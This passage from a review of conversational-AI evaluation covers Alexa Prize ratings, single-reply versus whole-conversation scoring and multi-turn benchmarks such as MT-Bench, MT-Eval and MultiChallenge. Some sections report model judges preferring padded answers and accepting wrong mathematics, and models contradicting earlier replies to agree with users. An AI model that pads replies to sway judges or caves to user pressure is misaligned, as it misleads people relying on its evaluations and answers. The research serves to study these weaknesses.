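The number of turns in a conversation predicts its rating only weakly, but few single measures do better. Fang, who led the Sounding Board team, analysed 41,076 of its conversations and found a correlation of 0.15 between the number of turns and the rating, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation. According to Fang, no earlier study had found a single measure that did better on individual conversations, but Fang found a few. The best was the share of turns in which the user went along with the bot's direction without reacting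 negatively (0.24). The share in which the user showed no interest in the content had a correlation of −0.17.

In Fang's tests, a model that combined all the available information about the user's side of the conversation reached 0.32 on new conversations. Adding the bot's words and the topics did not improve it. For this bot, at least, the user's responses were the best evidence of how a conversation had gone.

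Even people who listen to a conversation have trouble guessing its rating. Kim, Levy and Liu (2020), in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, asked annotators to judge how satisfied the user had been in 929 conversations. Their guesses correlated with the users' own ratings at 0.22. Similarly, Finch and Choi's expert judge agreed with Alexa Prize users barely more often than by chance.

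| Measure | Correlation with user ratings | What the correlation compares |
|---|---|---|
| Response error rate | −0.88 | Bots |
| Median duration | 0.81 | Bots |
| Combined score | 0.66 | Bots |
| Model trained on 60,000 conversations | 0.352 | Single conversations |
| Annotators' guesses | 0.22 | Single conversations |
| Number of turns | 0.15 | Single conversations with Sounding Board |

The annotators in Kim and colleagues' study also scored how satisfied the user sounded in each message. The average of these scores over a conversation correlated with the final rating at 0.28, compared with 0.11 for the score of a single message. Even the average left most of the variation in ratings unexplained.

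### Accidental launches, missing ratings and padding

Many conversations began by mistake. Fang read short conversations with Sounding Board and found that most had started because Alexa misheard a request. Juraska and colleagues report the same problem in 2021, with many conversations lasting only one or two turns. Some of these users still left a rating. Both teams removed very short conversations before analysing their results. This is sensible for finding out how well a bot talks, but it makes published averages depend on the minimum length each team chose.

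An experiment with Athena shows how much the selection of conversations can affect average ratings. The team compared two ways of choosing topics, one of them personalised, and kept only conversations of at least six turns in which the bot had suggested a topic. The personalised version averaged 4.02 stars and the other 3.85. Athena's usual average in the same competition was between 3.6 and 3.7, even without its shortest conversations. The comparison between the two versions is fair because the same filter applied to both, but the 4.02 average does not mean that Athena had reached the prize's threshold of 4.0.

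Ratings were also optional. About 20% of Athena's users gave one. The figure for Sounding Board was 43%, but that counts only conversations with at least three user turns. The average ratings are too high if people who enjoyed the conversation were more likely to rate it, or too low if annoyed users were, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. Venkatesh and colleagues found that users who had talked to the same bot at least twice gave an average rating of 2.8, compared with 3.0 among all users. People recruited to rate how engaging the bots were gave 2.4. Fang cites another team's finding that users in a great mood rated conversations 1.4 points higher than unhappy users did, a larger gap than any between the leading bots.

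Random assignment protected the bots from favouritism, but it also meant that a typical user met each bot only a few times and might not notice that it told everyone the same things. Guo, Metallinou and colleagues (2018), in *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots*, counted the distinct topic words, such as names of films or politicians, that the six leading bots used. One bot used only 904, while the other five used between 1,944 and 3,159. Its average rating was still 3.13, slightly above that of one of the more varied bots. Someone who talked to it every day might well have rated it lower.

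The 20-minute target gave teams an incentive to prolong conversations. PARADISE counts the length of a call against a system, whereas the Alexa Prize treated length as a sign of success. That makes sense for a chat with no task to finish, but a team can lengthen a conversation without improving it. In 2017 some teams added games and quizzes, and the average number of turns jumped twice, at the end of the semifinals and again in late September. Both times Amazon told the teams to remove the games and quizzes, and it banned them from the 2018 competition.

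A conversation can also become longer because the bot keeps misunderstanding and the user keeps trying again. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that a random sample of conversations suggested the effect was negligible. Requiring a high rating as well as a long conversation limits both problems, since a user who has to keep repeating themselves is unlikely to give four stars.

### Which part of the conversation earned the rating?

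A user might enjoy ten minutes about films, lose interest during two minutes about politics, and give the whole conversation three stars. To improve its bot, the team needs to know that politics was the problem. Several groups therefore divided conversations by topic, which recovers some of the diagnostic detail of episodic evaluation without interrupting the user for more ratings.

Guo and colleagues built a program that assigns a topic to each message and reply. When both sides stay on one topic for at least two turns in a row, those turns form a sub-conversation. Small talk has no topic of its own, so a turn in which the user just says "cool" and the bot carries on about music still counts as a turn about music. The depth of a conversation is the average length of its sub-conversations:

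$D = (l_1 + ... + l_m)/m$

Here $m$ is the number of sub-conversations and $l_j$ is the number of turns in sub-conversation $j$. A conversation with four turns on music and then two on politics has a depth of $(4 + 2)/2 = 3$. One that changes topic every two turns has a depth of 2, however long it lasts.

Across the 15 bots of 2017, average depth correlated with average ratings at 0.707, compared with 0.575 for conversation length. Guo and colleagues conclude that users like long conversations but prefer bots that stay on a subject. With only 15 bots, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance, though the conclusion is plausible and would explain why padding is a bad strategy. The measure also depends on the topic program, which they trained mostly on questions and could not check against correct labels for the competition's conversations.

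The Athena team used a scoring function that divides the credit for a rating among the topics discussed. For each topic, it multiplies the number of utterances on that topic in a conversation by the conversation's rating, then adds up the results:

$score_k = r_1n_{1k} + r_2n_{2k} + ... + r_Cn_{Ck}$

Here, $r_c$ is the rating of conversation $c$, $n_{ck}$ is the number of its utterances on topic $k$, and $C$ is the number of rated conversations. The team then converted each total to standard deviations above or below the average. Athena used such scores to decide which topics to suggest to users.

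The function matches the competition's aims closely because it rewards both ratings and length, but it can give a topic more credit for a long conversation that the user disliked than for a short one that the user liked. Suppose one user gives five stars to a conversation with 10 utterances about films, and another gives two stars to one with 30. The first conversation adds 50 to the score for films, and the second adds 60. Because the function adds up conversations instead of averaging them, a topic also gains just by coming up often.

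Counting length changed which of Athena's topics ranked highest. Judged only by the ratings of the conversations in which they appeared, the best topics were animals, comic books, Harry Potter, hobbies and video games. With the scoring function, films and music replaced comic books and Harry Potter in the top group. Dinosaurs, news and sports were among the few topics that did poorly on ratings alone.

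A more basic problem is that the function gives every part of a conversation the same rating. Fang tested whether this is reasonable using 250 pairs of segments on the same topic from different conversations. Judges decided which segment in each pair the user had probably enjoyed more. The ratings of the whole conversations barely predicted their choices, with a correlation of 0.05. A neural network that learned to build a conversation's rating from scores for its segments did better, at 0.21, and reached 0.34 when both segments came from the same conversation. These figures are modest, but they suggest that a conversation's overall rating is a poor measure of any one part of it.

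Segment scores helped Fang find faults in Sounding Board. Quantum physics was among the lowest-scoring topics. Users often raised it, but the bot had only three items about it besides news headlines. Segments also scored badly when the bot took a new topic from a user's passing remark. When a user said the music in a film was good, for example, the bot offered to say something interesting about music.

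In 2018, Amazon also evaluated individual replies. Khatri and colleagues had annotators read about 15,000 conversations from the beginning and answer five yes-or-no questions about each reply, without seeing what came later. They judged about 80% of replies comprehensible but only 16% interesting. This gap is useful to developers because it shows that making sense was no longer the main difficulty.

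### ConvAI2 and the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge

The ConvAI2 competition (2018) used both static and interactive evaluation. Each speaker received a few sentences describing a character, and the two speakers had to get to know each other. The organisers first used automatic measures of how well a system could predict or choose the next reply in conversations between people. Paid workers then chatted with the best systems and rated how much they enjoyed it. Hugging Face's entry led on the automatic measures, but the people who talked to the systems preferred another entry, Lost in Conversation. Some systems that were good at predicting the next reply repeated themselves or asked too many questions when talking with people.

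The ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (2020) had one task in which systems replied to fixed transcripts and another in which they talked to real users over the internet. Systems from the same family, Baidu's PLATO-2, came first in both. This is only weak evidence that the two kinds of evaluation agree, because the first task also required systems to use supplied facts.

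## Do scores for single replies predict how a whole conversation goes?

Scores for single replies sometimes predict how a whole conversation goes. Several teams compared the two between 2019 and 2022, using systems much weaker than current language models. The better system often scored higher on single replies when the difference between systems was large enough to show in one reply. These scores were less reliable when the supplied conversation history left out the system's own mistakes, or when the quality of a conversation depended on something a single reply can't show, such as repetition.

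### Static and live ratings of the same chatbots

Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, had people judge 12 small chatbots on single replies and on whole conversations. The bots came in six pairs, and one bot in each pair had extra training to help it follow the tone and meaning of a conversation. In the static test, crowdworkers read an excerpt from a film script or a Reddit thread, then chose between the two bots' replies or declared a tie. In the interactive test, people chatted with one bot for at least three turns and rated it, which produced 565 ratings.

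The interactive ratings showed that the extra training helped (p = 0.003). In the static comparisons, the improved bot won more often than it lost in all six pairs, but the results were very noisy. Between 27% and 39% of comparisons were ties, and in one pair the improved bot won 36.9% of the time and lost 36.6%. The confidence intervals for wins and losses overlapped in five of the six pairs. Agreement between judges was barely above chance, with median kappas of 0.176 for the film-script bots and 0.120 for the Reddit bots.

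A reply can seem reasonable in an excerpt but not in the full conversation. One of the bots answered "you're weird" with "I'm sorry", which is reasonable on its own. But in the live conversation, it had just apologised twice to a user who felt sad, adding that it didn't want to know.

Because live ratings are expensive, Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tried self-play, in which a bot talks to itself. Each bot held 100 such conversations of ten turns. A formula scored them on sentiment, on how closely each message related to the one before, and on signs of engagement such as questions. To score each bot, the researchers chose the formula's weights to predict people's ratings of the other bots. The scores correlated with people's ratings of quality at more than 0.7, compared with less than 0.5 for earlier automatic metrics. With only 12 bots, though, the true correlation could plausibly be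 anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

### Histories written by people

In the static test above, unlike in a live conversation, judges see only one reply and the bot did not write the history. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) examined only the effect of the history, using QuAC, a collection of conversations in which one person asks questions about a passage that only the other can see. In the standard test, a model receives each recorded question along with the human's correct answers to the earlier ones, regardless of how the model answered them.

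Li and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. The first kept the recorded questions but put the model's own answers in the history. In the second, people held 1,446 conversations with four models about 100 passages, asking 15,059 questions of their own. Annotators then checked the models' answers.

| | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded questions, correct answers in the history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
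| Recorded questions, model's own answers in the history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Live questions from people (percentage correct) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer, so only the rankings can be compared with the last row. Every model scored lower when the history contained its own answers. *Do not let the history haunt you* (2020) had earlier found a similar drop on another set of questions. GraphFlow lost the most, 15.3 points, and fell from third place to last, where it also ranked in live conversation. ExCorD had a clear lead over HAM on the standard test, but that lead disappeared when people asked the questions.

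GraphFlow's main weakness was that it often failed to recognise when the passage did not contain the answer. On answerable questions alone, it beat BERT in live conversation, by 83.2% to 75.9%. Even on those questions, it ranked first of the four models in the standard test but third in the live test.

Using the model's own answers can cause conversation drift, because the recorded questions still follow up on what a person said. In one conversation, the questioner asks for the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb. The recorded human answer names the song, but the model replies that it cannot answer, so "it" in the next recorded question, "How did it fare?", has nothing to refer to. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations with ExCorD and found that 23% of the questions became invalid for this or a similar reason. They wrote a program to detect and repair unclear references, which brought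 the results closer to those from live conversations for most pairs of models. But the repaired evaluation still agreed with people on fewer than 70% of passages about which of two models did better.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, call the same problem "policy mismatch" in systems that make bookings.

Live conversation is not always harder for models, because users may ask easier questions when it goes badly. About a third of the questions that people put to BERT, HAM and ExCorD were unanswerable, compared with a fifth in the original data. People also asked more open questions, such as "What else is interesting?", which the models nearly always got right. Li and colleagues think people asked such questions because a poor answer leaves little to follow up.

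### A two-state illustration

A simple model shows how supplied history can give a false picture. It is an illustration devised here, with invented numbers, and does not come from any of the studies. At every turn a system is either on track or off track. A system on track slips with probability $e$, and a system off track recovers with probability $r$. If $p_t$ is the chance of being on track after turn $t$, then

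$p_{t+1} = (1 - e)p_t + r(1 - p_t)$

For a system that starts on track, this gives

$p_t = r/(r + e) + (e/(r + e))(1 - e - r)^t$

Suppose that $e = 0.05$. A test that supplies a clean history puts the system back on track before every turn, so the system scores 95% whatever the value of $r$.

| Chance of recovery at each turn ($r$) | Score with clean supplied history | On track after 10 live turns | On track in a very long conversation |
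|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 50% |
| 0 | 95% | 60% | 0% |

The single-reply score is close to the truth when a system recovers well, but it is far too high when recovery is poor, and it can even rank two systems in the wrong order. A system that slips 8% of the time but recovers half the time would score 92% with clean history, which is lower than the system in the middle row. After ten live turns, it would be on track 86% of the time, much more often than that system.

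The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that after one mistake the program may face situations the expert never demonstrated, which leads to more mistakes. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), the total loss can grow with the square of the number of steps if the program cannot get back on track. In the bottom row of the table, a ten-turn conversation has 2.4 off-track turns on average, compared with the 0.5 predicted from the clean test.

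The model assumes that all slips are equally serious, that all turns are equally difficult, and that both probabilities stay fixed, although a mistake may be harder to undo the longer it stands. It leaves out the user, who may correct the system, give up, or switch to easier questions, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. It also doesn't cover requests that arrive in pieces, such as the gradual snowball problem.

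There is also some evidence that language models can recover from their own mistakes. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) compared how models continue text written by people with how they continue their own. They did somewhat worse with their own text, but the loss was limited and did not grow as the text got longer. The experiment used continuous text without a user, so the results may not apply to conversation.

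### Good parts and working systems

A booking system traditionally has separate parts that interpret the user's message, keep track of what the user wants, decide what to do next and word the reply. Researchers usually test each part alone, with input that contains no errors from the other parts. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared 16 complete systems, two made of a single model and the rest assembled from such parts. A program played a user who wanted, for example, a Japanese restaurant in the city centre. A conversation succeeded only if the system met all the user's requirements and supplied all the requested information within 20 turns.

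| Models compared | Score when tested alone | Success of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting messages: BERT, MILU | 86.2, 83.3 (F1) | 80.9%, 77.6% |
| Tracking what the user wants: TRADE, SUMBT | 48.6%, 46.7% (turns with every detail right) | 22.4%, 27.8% |
| Wording the reply: SCLSTM, retrieval of stored sentences | 51.6, 33.1 (BLEU) | 43.0%, 80.9% |
| Deciding and wording together: LaRL, HDSA, MDRG | 79.2%, 68.9%, 61.0% (single-turn success) | 47.7%, 34.3%, 19.2% |
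| One model for everything: DAMD, TSCP | 60.4%, 45.3% (single-turn success) | 48.5%, 11.8% |

The ranking reversed in the second and third rows. The reversal for wording is probably due more to BLEU than to scoring single turns. SCLSTM's sentences were closer to the reference sentences, but some left out details or added unnecessary ones. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that these errors matter more to someone making a booking than similarity to a reference does.

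In the last two rows, where the single-turn test measured success directly, the systems in each row kept their order in whole conversations, but every score fell. Comparing across the two rows is riskier. LaRL scored much higher than DAMD on single turns, yet the complete systems were almost equal. LaRL's single-turn test supplied a correct record of what the user wanted, which DAMD had to infer.

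In one failed conversation, a system missed the price range that the simulated user had asked for, then never gave the postcode that the user kept requesting. A conversation like this has almost no chance of recovery. In a separate set of tests, with 100 goals at each level of difficulty, the gaps between systems widened as tasks got longer. The best system succeeded on 87% of tasks in one subject area, such as trains, and 69% of tasks that covered three, while LaRL fell from 55% to zero.

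Takanobu and colleagues also had people try five of the systems. The best one again came first, with 62% success, and the LaRL and DAMD systems tied at 23%. People did not test TRADE or SCLSTM, so the evidence for both reversals comes only from the simulated user.

### From good replies to good conversations

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) reports ratings of 124 complete conversations in which one side was Google's Meena, the 2018 Loebner Prize winner Mitsuku, or a person. Five workers rated three replies from each conversation and then the conversation as a whole, without knowing who had written the replies.

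On single replies, Meena averaged 4.19 out of 5, ahead of people at 3.85 and Mitsuku at 3.81. On whole conversations, people came first with 4.60, followed by Meena with 4.11 and Mitsuku with 3.10. Each speaker was continuing from its own earlier replies, so supplied history cannot explain the reversal. The workers found Meena's replies more interesting and specific than people's, but thought people explored topics in more depth and had more likeable personalities. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that a weaker reply sometimes leads to a better conversation later. Still, Meena beat Mitsuku on both measures, so the single-reply scores ranked the two chatbots correctly.

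How well scores for single replies predict a conversation's rating also depends on who rates the conversation. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022), in *What is wrong with you?*, had annotators mark each reply in a set of Alexa Prize conversations as appropriate or not. The average mark correlated at 0.50 with the annotators' ratings of whole conversations, but at only 0.16 with the users' ratings. The annotators gave both scores in the first comparison, which may explain part of the difference. They could also reread the transcript, while users only heard the conversation and may have forgotten parts of it. The average sentiment of the user's messages correlated more strongly with users' ratings, at 0.38.

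A plain average may also weight the turns wrongly. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that later turns had more effect on the final rating, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that a bad first impression was hard to overcome. *Soda-Eval* (2024) argues for using the lowest turn score, because a conversation with a critical error can hardly be good. But that rule gave most conversations in its data a score of 2, so it did little to distinguish them.

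For task-oriented systems, *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) found that combined turn-level signals help predict ratings of whole conversations. It recommends using them with features of the entire conversation.

### Which method separates two chatbots?

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested five ways of judging chatbots. They compared a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with three others: one that gave shorter replies, one that had only 90 million parameters, and one that had not had its final training on dialogue. They expected the first version to be better than each of the others, so they treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. The table shows how often it won when evaluators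 judged which bot people would prefer for a long conversation.

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the model without dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between two conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choose between two conversations of a bot with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rate each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
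| Rate the whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Choosing between replies was by far the best way to detect a model's lack of dialogue training. The model without this training often said things that made little sense in context, which is obvious to someone talking with it. Differences in length were easier to see by comparing two conversations side by side. The larger and smaller models were hard to tell apart by any method, though judgements of whole conversations did slightly better overall. Smith and colleagues caution that three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

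The turn-by-turn figures also depend on how the researchers counted. They left out the opening turns and named the bot that won more of the remaining turns the winner of each conversation. Counting every choice equally reduces the 93% to 80%, which is still the highest in its column. Opening turns were a poor guide because the larger model seldom began with "Hi" or "Hello", and people preferred the smaller one's greeting.

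When people choose between replies, the conversation continues from the one they prefer. This makes the comparison sensitive, but it also removes the worse reply from the history, so neither bot has to continue from all of its own mistakes.

Judgements of single replies are useful only if judges can make them consistently. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to people in crisis, clinicians' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.64 on the final reply but about 0.03 on turn-by-turn labels for the same conversations. The researchers withdrew their analysis of how the models changed from turn to turn.

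Current models also rank similarly, but not identically, on single requests and longer conversations. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, but the model that came sixth on single requests came first in conversation.

### FED and DynaEval

Mehri and Eskenazi used their ratings to test FED, an automatic metric that works at both levels without reference answers or training on human ratings. It uses DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit conversations, to estimate how a user would react. If a reply is interesting, "Wow! Very interesting." should be a more likely response than "That's really boring." For a history $h$, a reply $a$, positive reactions $p_1, ..., p_m$ and negative reactions $n_1, ..., n_k$, the score is

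$FED = [D(h, a, p_1) + ... + D(h, a, p_m)] - [D(h, a, n_1) + ... + D(h, a, n_k)]$

where $D$ is the logarithm of the probability that DialoGPT gives to a reaction. To score a whole conversation, FED uses reactions to the conversation instead of to one reply. The negative reactions are more informative, because people may complain that a reply is irrelevant but rarely praise one for being relevant. *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2022) later found that the negative reactions alone agreed to some extent with human ratings.

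FED's overall scores had a correlation of 0.443 with human ratings for whole conversations and 0.209 for single replies. The correlation was highest for depth of topic (0.522). It was only 0.116 for consistency, perhaps because people on Reddit seldom point out contradictions. For single replies in Ghazarian and colleagues' Alexa Prize conversations, FED's correlation with human ratings was close to zero.

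*DynaEval* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) scores a conversation as a whole. It represents each message as a point in a network and links it to nearby messages. The kind of link depends on who spoke and in what order. A neural network passes information along the links, then averages the results into a single score. The researchers trained it to score real conversations higher than copies in which they had replaced one message with one from elsewhere or shuffled one speaker's messages.

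On Mehri and Eskenazi's data, DynaEval's scores had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.482 for whole conversations and 0.264 for single replies. DynaEval was better than FED at judging coherence and consistency, but worse on depth and diversity. Three metrics that average scores for single replies had correlations of only 0.123 to 0.288 for whole conversations. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their view that evaluating single replies may not be enough. However, those metrics were also poor at judging single replies, where none had a correlation with people's overall ratings above 0.195, so averaging may not be the reason they did poorly on whole conversations.

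FED and DynaEval agree with human raters far less than the raters agree with each other, which was 0.83 for whole conversations. Their performance also varies by dataset. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that both metrics did well on whole conversations from two collections of chats with recent systems, but less well on two other datasets.

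## How do multi-turn benchmarks for language models score a conversation?

Before ChatGPT, most tests of language models contained no conversation. The models had learned to continue text, so researchers gave them exam questions and programming problems whose short answers a program could check. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out that such tests miss much of what people value in a chatbot. They trained Meta's LLaMA-13B on conversations that users had shared and called the result Vicuna-13B. The two models' scores on the MMLU exam were fairly close, at 47.0 for LLaMA and 52.1 for Vicuna, but on MT-Bench, a new test of two-turn conversations, LLaMA scored 2.61 out of 10 and Vicuna scored 6.39.

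### Two turns and a model judge

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In another, it receives the function $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and has to find $f(2)$, then the value of $x$ for which $f(x) = 0$. Since $f(2) = 0$, a correct first answer reveals the second. The model's first reply stays in the conversation history, so a model that gets $f(2)$ wrong doesn't have this help in the second turn.

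In MT-Bench, GPT-4 marks each reply out of 10, and the benchmark score is the average of all 160 marks. In 2023, GPT-4 itself scored 8.99 and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. A longer version, MT-Bench++, adds six follow-up questions to each conversation, according to *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025).

### How reliable are model judges?

A model judge can mark one reply, choose between two, or compare a reply with a reference answer. To test whether people would agree with its choices, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, judge MT-Bench conversations from six models. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, and they agreed with each other 81%. With ties included, the figures for first turns were 66% and 63%. Agreement was nearly 100% when one model was far better, but only about 70% when the two were close, as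 models at the top of a leaderboard usually are.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for particular biases:

- **Position.** When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 made the same choice 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. Both usually favoured whichever answer came first. Running each comparison in both orders, and counting a disagreement as a tie, deals with most of this problem.
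- **Length.** They padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.
- **Their own answers.** GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. However, both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the evidence for this bias was inconclusive.
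- **Mistakes in the reply.** GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. This fell to 3 of 20 when it first solved the problem alone and then used its solution as a reference.

When the researchers gave GPT-4 the two turns in separate prompts, it sometimes misidentified the earlier reply the user meant. Showing it both complete conversations in one prompt greatly reduced the problem.

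These judges are now old, but agreement with people's preferences is still a weaker standard than correctness. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of model judges, a GPT-4o judge that first wrote its own reference answer scored 57%, while guessing between two replies would score about 50%. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) examined one kind of attack on AI agents and compared a judge's verdicts with a record of what the agents had executed. The attack success rates from the two sources differed by 73 to 100 percentage points.

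### Whose replies are in the history?

*MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) contains 168 longer conversations with 1,170 turns, or about seven each. The team first studied real chatbot conversations and found four common patterns: users expected the model to remember an earlier instruction, asked for several things on one topic, refined a request, or followed up on the last reply. GPT-4 scores most replies out of 10, while simple rules score the memory tasks. A model's overall score is its average across the four patterns. In 2024, GPT-4 led with 9.03, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.72.

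For every pattern except follow-up questions, Kwan and colleagues also wrote a single-turn version of each MT-Eval request that contained all the necessary information, a control that MT-Bench lacks. All 11 models did worse on average in conversation than on the single-turn versions. GPT-4 fell only from 9.17 to 8.84, but Llama-2-chat-13B fell from 7.55 to 5.47. That drop put Llama behind Vicuna-13B, which scored 7.10 on single requests and 6.45 in conversation.

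In these conversations, each model continued from its own replies. The effect of this was measured by replacing those replies with correct ones, which GPT-4 had written and people had checked. On the memory tasks, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 3.21 to 7.11, while GPT-4, which already made few errors, rose only from 9.71 to 9.89. On requests that shared only a topic, the correct replies hardly helped any model.

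Kwan and colleagues say the improvement occurs because correct replies stop early errors from spreading and serve as examples of what a good reply looks like. In a further experiment, models had to sort documents into categories after seeing earlier documents with random labels. Vicuna-13B's accuracy fell from 75% with no history to 28% by the tenth turn, and GPT-4's fell from 93% to 82%.

The other large benchmark of 2024 always supplies the history. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MT-Bench-101*, had GPT-4 write conversations for 13 tasks and kept those that five annotators all considered good, which left 1,388 conversations with 4,208 turns. The tasks cover three broad abilities:

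- Perceptivity is the ability to use what came earlier, for example to work out what "it" refers to or to ignore an old topic.
- Adaptability means responding well to feedback and new conditions. In one conversation, the model correctly names Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open, and the user objects that it was Dominic Thiem. The model should stand by its answer.
- Interactivity covers asking questions, either to clarify an unclear request or to keep the conversation going.

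GPT-4 marks each reply out of 10, and the lowest mark becomes the score for the conversation. Marks of 9, 9 and 2 therefore give a score of 2, whereas the average would be 6.7. As in *Soda-Eval*, the reasoning is that one failed reply can ruin a conversation. In a check on 100 conversations, this rule agreed with human experts 87% of the time, compared with 75% for the average. The experts agreed with one another 80% of the time. GPT-4 had the highest overall score in 2024, at 8.86. Mathematical reasoning was the hardest task for the 21 models as a group.

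Bai and colleagues supplied the history for the usual reasons of coherence and equal conditions, but their results show a drawback. When they ran a small model, ChatGLM3-6B, on two of the tasks, its marks rose from turn to turn with the supplied replies but fell with its own. The researchers call the improvement illusory because the model was picking up the style and pattern of the good replies it was given. Taking the lowest mark limits this effect, since a poor early reply still counts in full.

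### Grading only the last reply

By early 2025, leading models had near-perfect scores on MT-Bench and MT-Eval. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) therefore built *MultiChallenge* from conversations that models still failed. One language model played a user and tried to provoke mistakes from six leading models. People then edited these conversations, and a conversation entered the benchmark only if at least three of the six models failed it. The final set contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, averaging five turns and about 1,200 words.

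The model under test receives the whole conversation history and writes only the final reply. In one example, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes for her. The other conversations test whether a model keeps following an instruction from the first turn, edits the right version of a document, or avoids contradicting an earlier reply just to agree with the user.

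For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question that a model judge can answer from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the recipes contain nuts. The judge agreed with human raters 94% of the time with these questions, but only 37% when it had to assess the reply from the full conversation. The researchers had to leave out conversations whose question was too hard for the judge. Each question also checks only one requirement, so a nut-free recipe passes even if it is otherwise bad.

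The benchmark score is the average of the pass rates in the four categories. Since the categories differ in size, each of the 41 document-editing conversations counts nearly three times as much as each of the 113 about remembering the user's details.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score in the original test, 41.4%, and GPT-4o had 12.5%. Those scores are low partly because the researchers chose conversations that these models had failed, a bias they acknowledge. About a year later Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, revised the tasks and grading, then tested the latest models. The best, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 65.67. Scale Labs now lists GPT 6.1 Sol first with 81.95, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.70 and Muse Spark with 75.52. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of the three is uncertain. Because the tasks and grading changed, the rise from 41 to 82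 is only a rough measure of progress.

### Instructions that build up over 50 turns

Scores on MultiChallenge showed no clear trend with the number of turns, but its longest conversations have only ten. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 50-turn conversations in *SEQUOR*. They collected 1,446 instructions about style and format from real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns". They wrote 50 everyday questions for each of 200 invented users and combined them with the instructions in seven ways, giving 1,400 conversations.

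The user's messages are fixed in advance, and the model's own replies stay in the history. Conversation drift is less of a problem here than in the question-answering tests with recorded questions, because the user asks new questions instead of reacting to the replies. A model judge checks each reply against every instruction in force at that point, and the reply passes only if it follows all of them. The main result is the percentage of replies that pass at each turn, averaged over conversations.

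| Instructions | Fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50, average of all models | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | More than 11% |
| Three, all given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start and two added later | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

When a new instruction replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation, so length alone does not explain the decline. After the new instruction, accuracy fell faster than it had before.

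Some of the decline may come from the test itself, because the researchers removed the oldest turns when a conversation became too long for a model. Those turns could include the instruction the model was supposed to follow. Removing turns cannot explain the result in the last row of the table, where every active instruction was at most 15 turns old.

The judge is another possible cause. In a separate check, it wrongly failed 11.5% of replies that followed an instruction, but passed only 0.7% of those that broke one. If such errors were independent, a perfect model would pass 88.5% of the time with one instruction and about 69% with three, a drop of about a fifth. This would explain some of the 63% fall, but none of the fall with a single instruction.

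The test covered ten open-weight models and one small commercial model. It leaves open how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which Zheng and colleagues introduced together with MT-Bench, is a website where anyone can chat with two anonymous models at once, using their own questions. Both models receive the same messages, and the user votes for the one they prefer before learning which models they were. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

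The Arena turns these votes into ratings inspired by those of chess players. In the standard chess formula, a player with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$P = 1/(1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400})$

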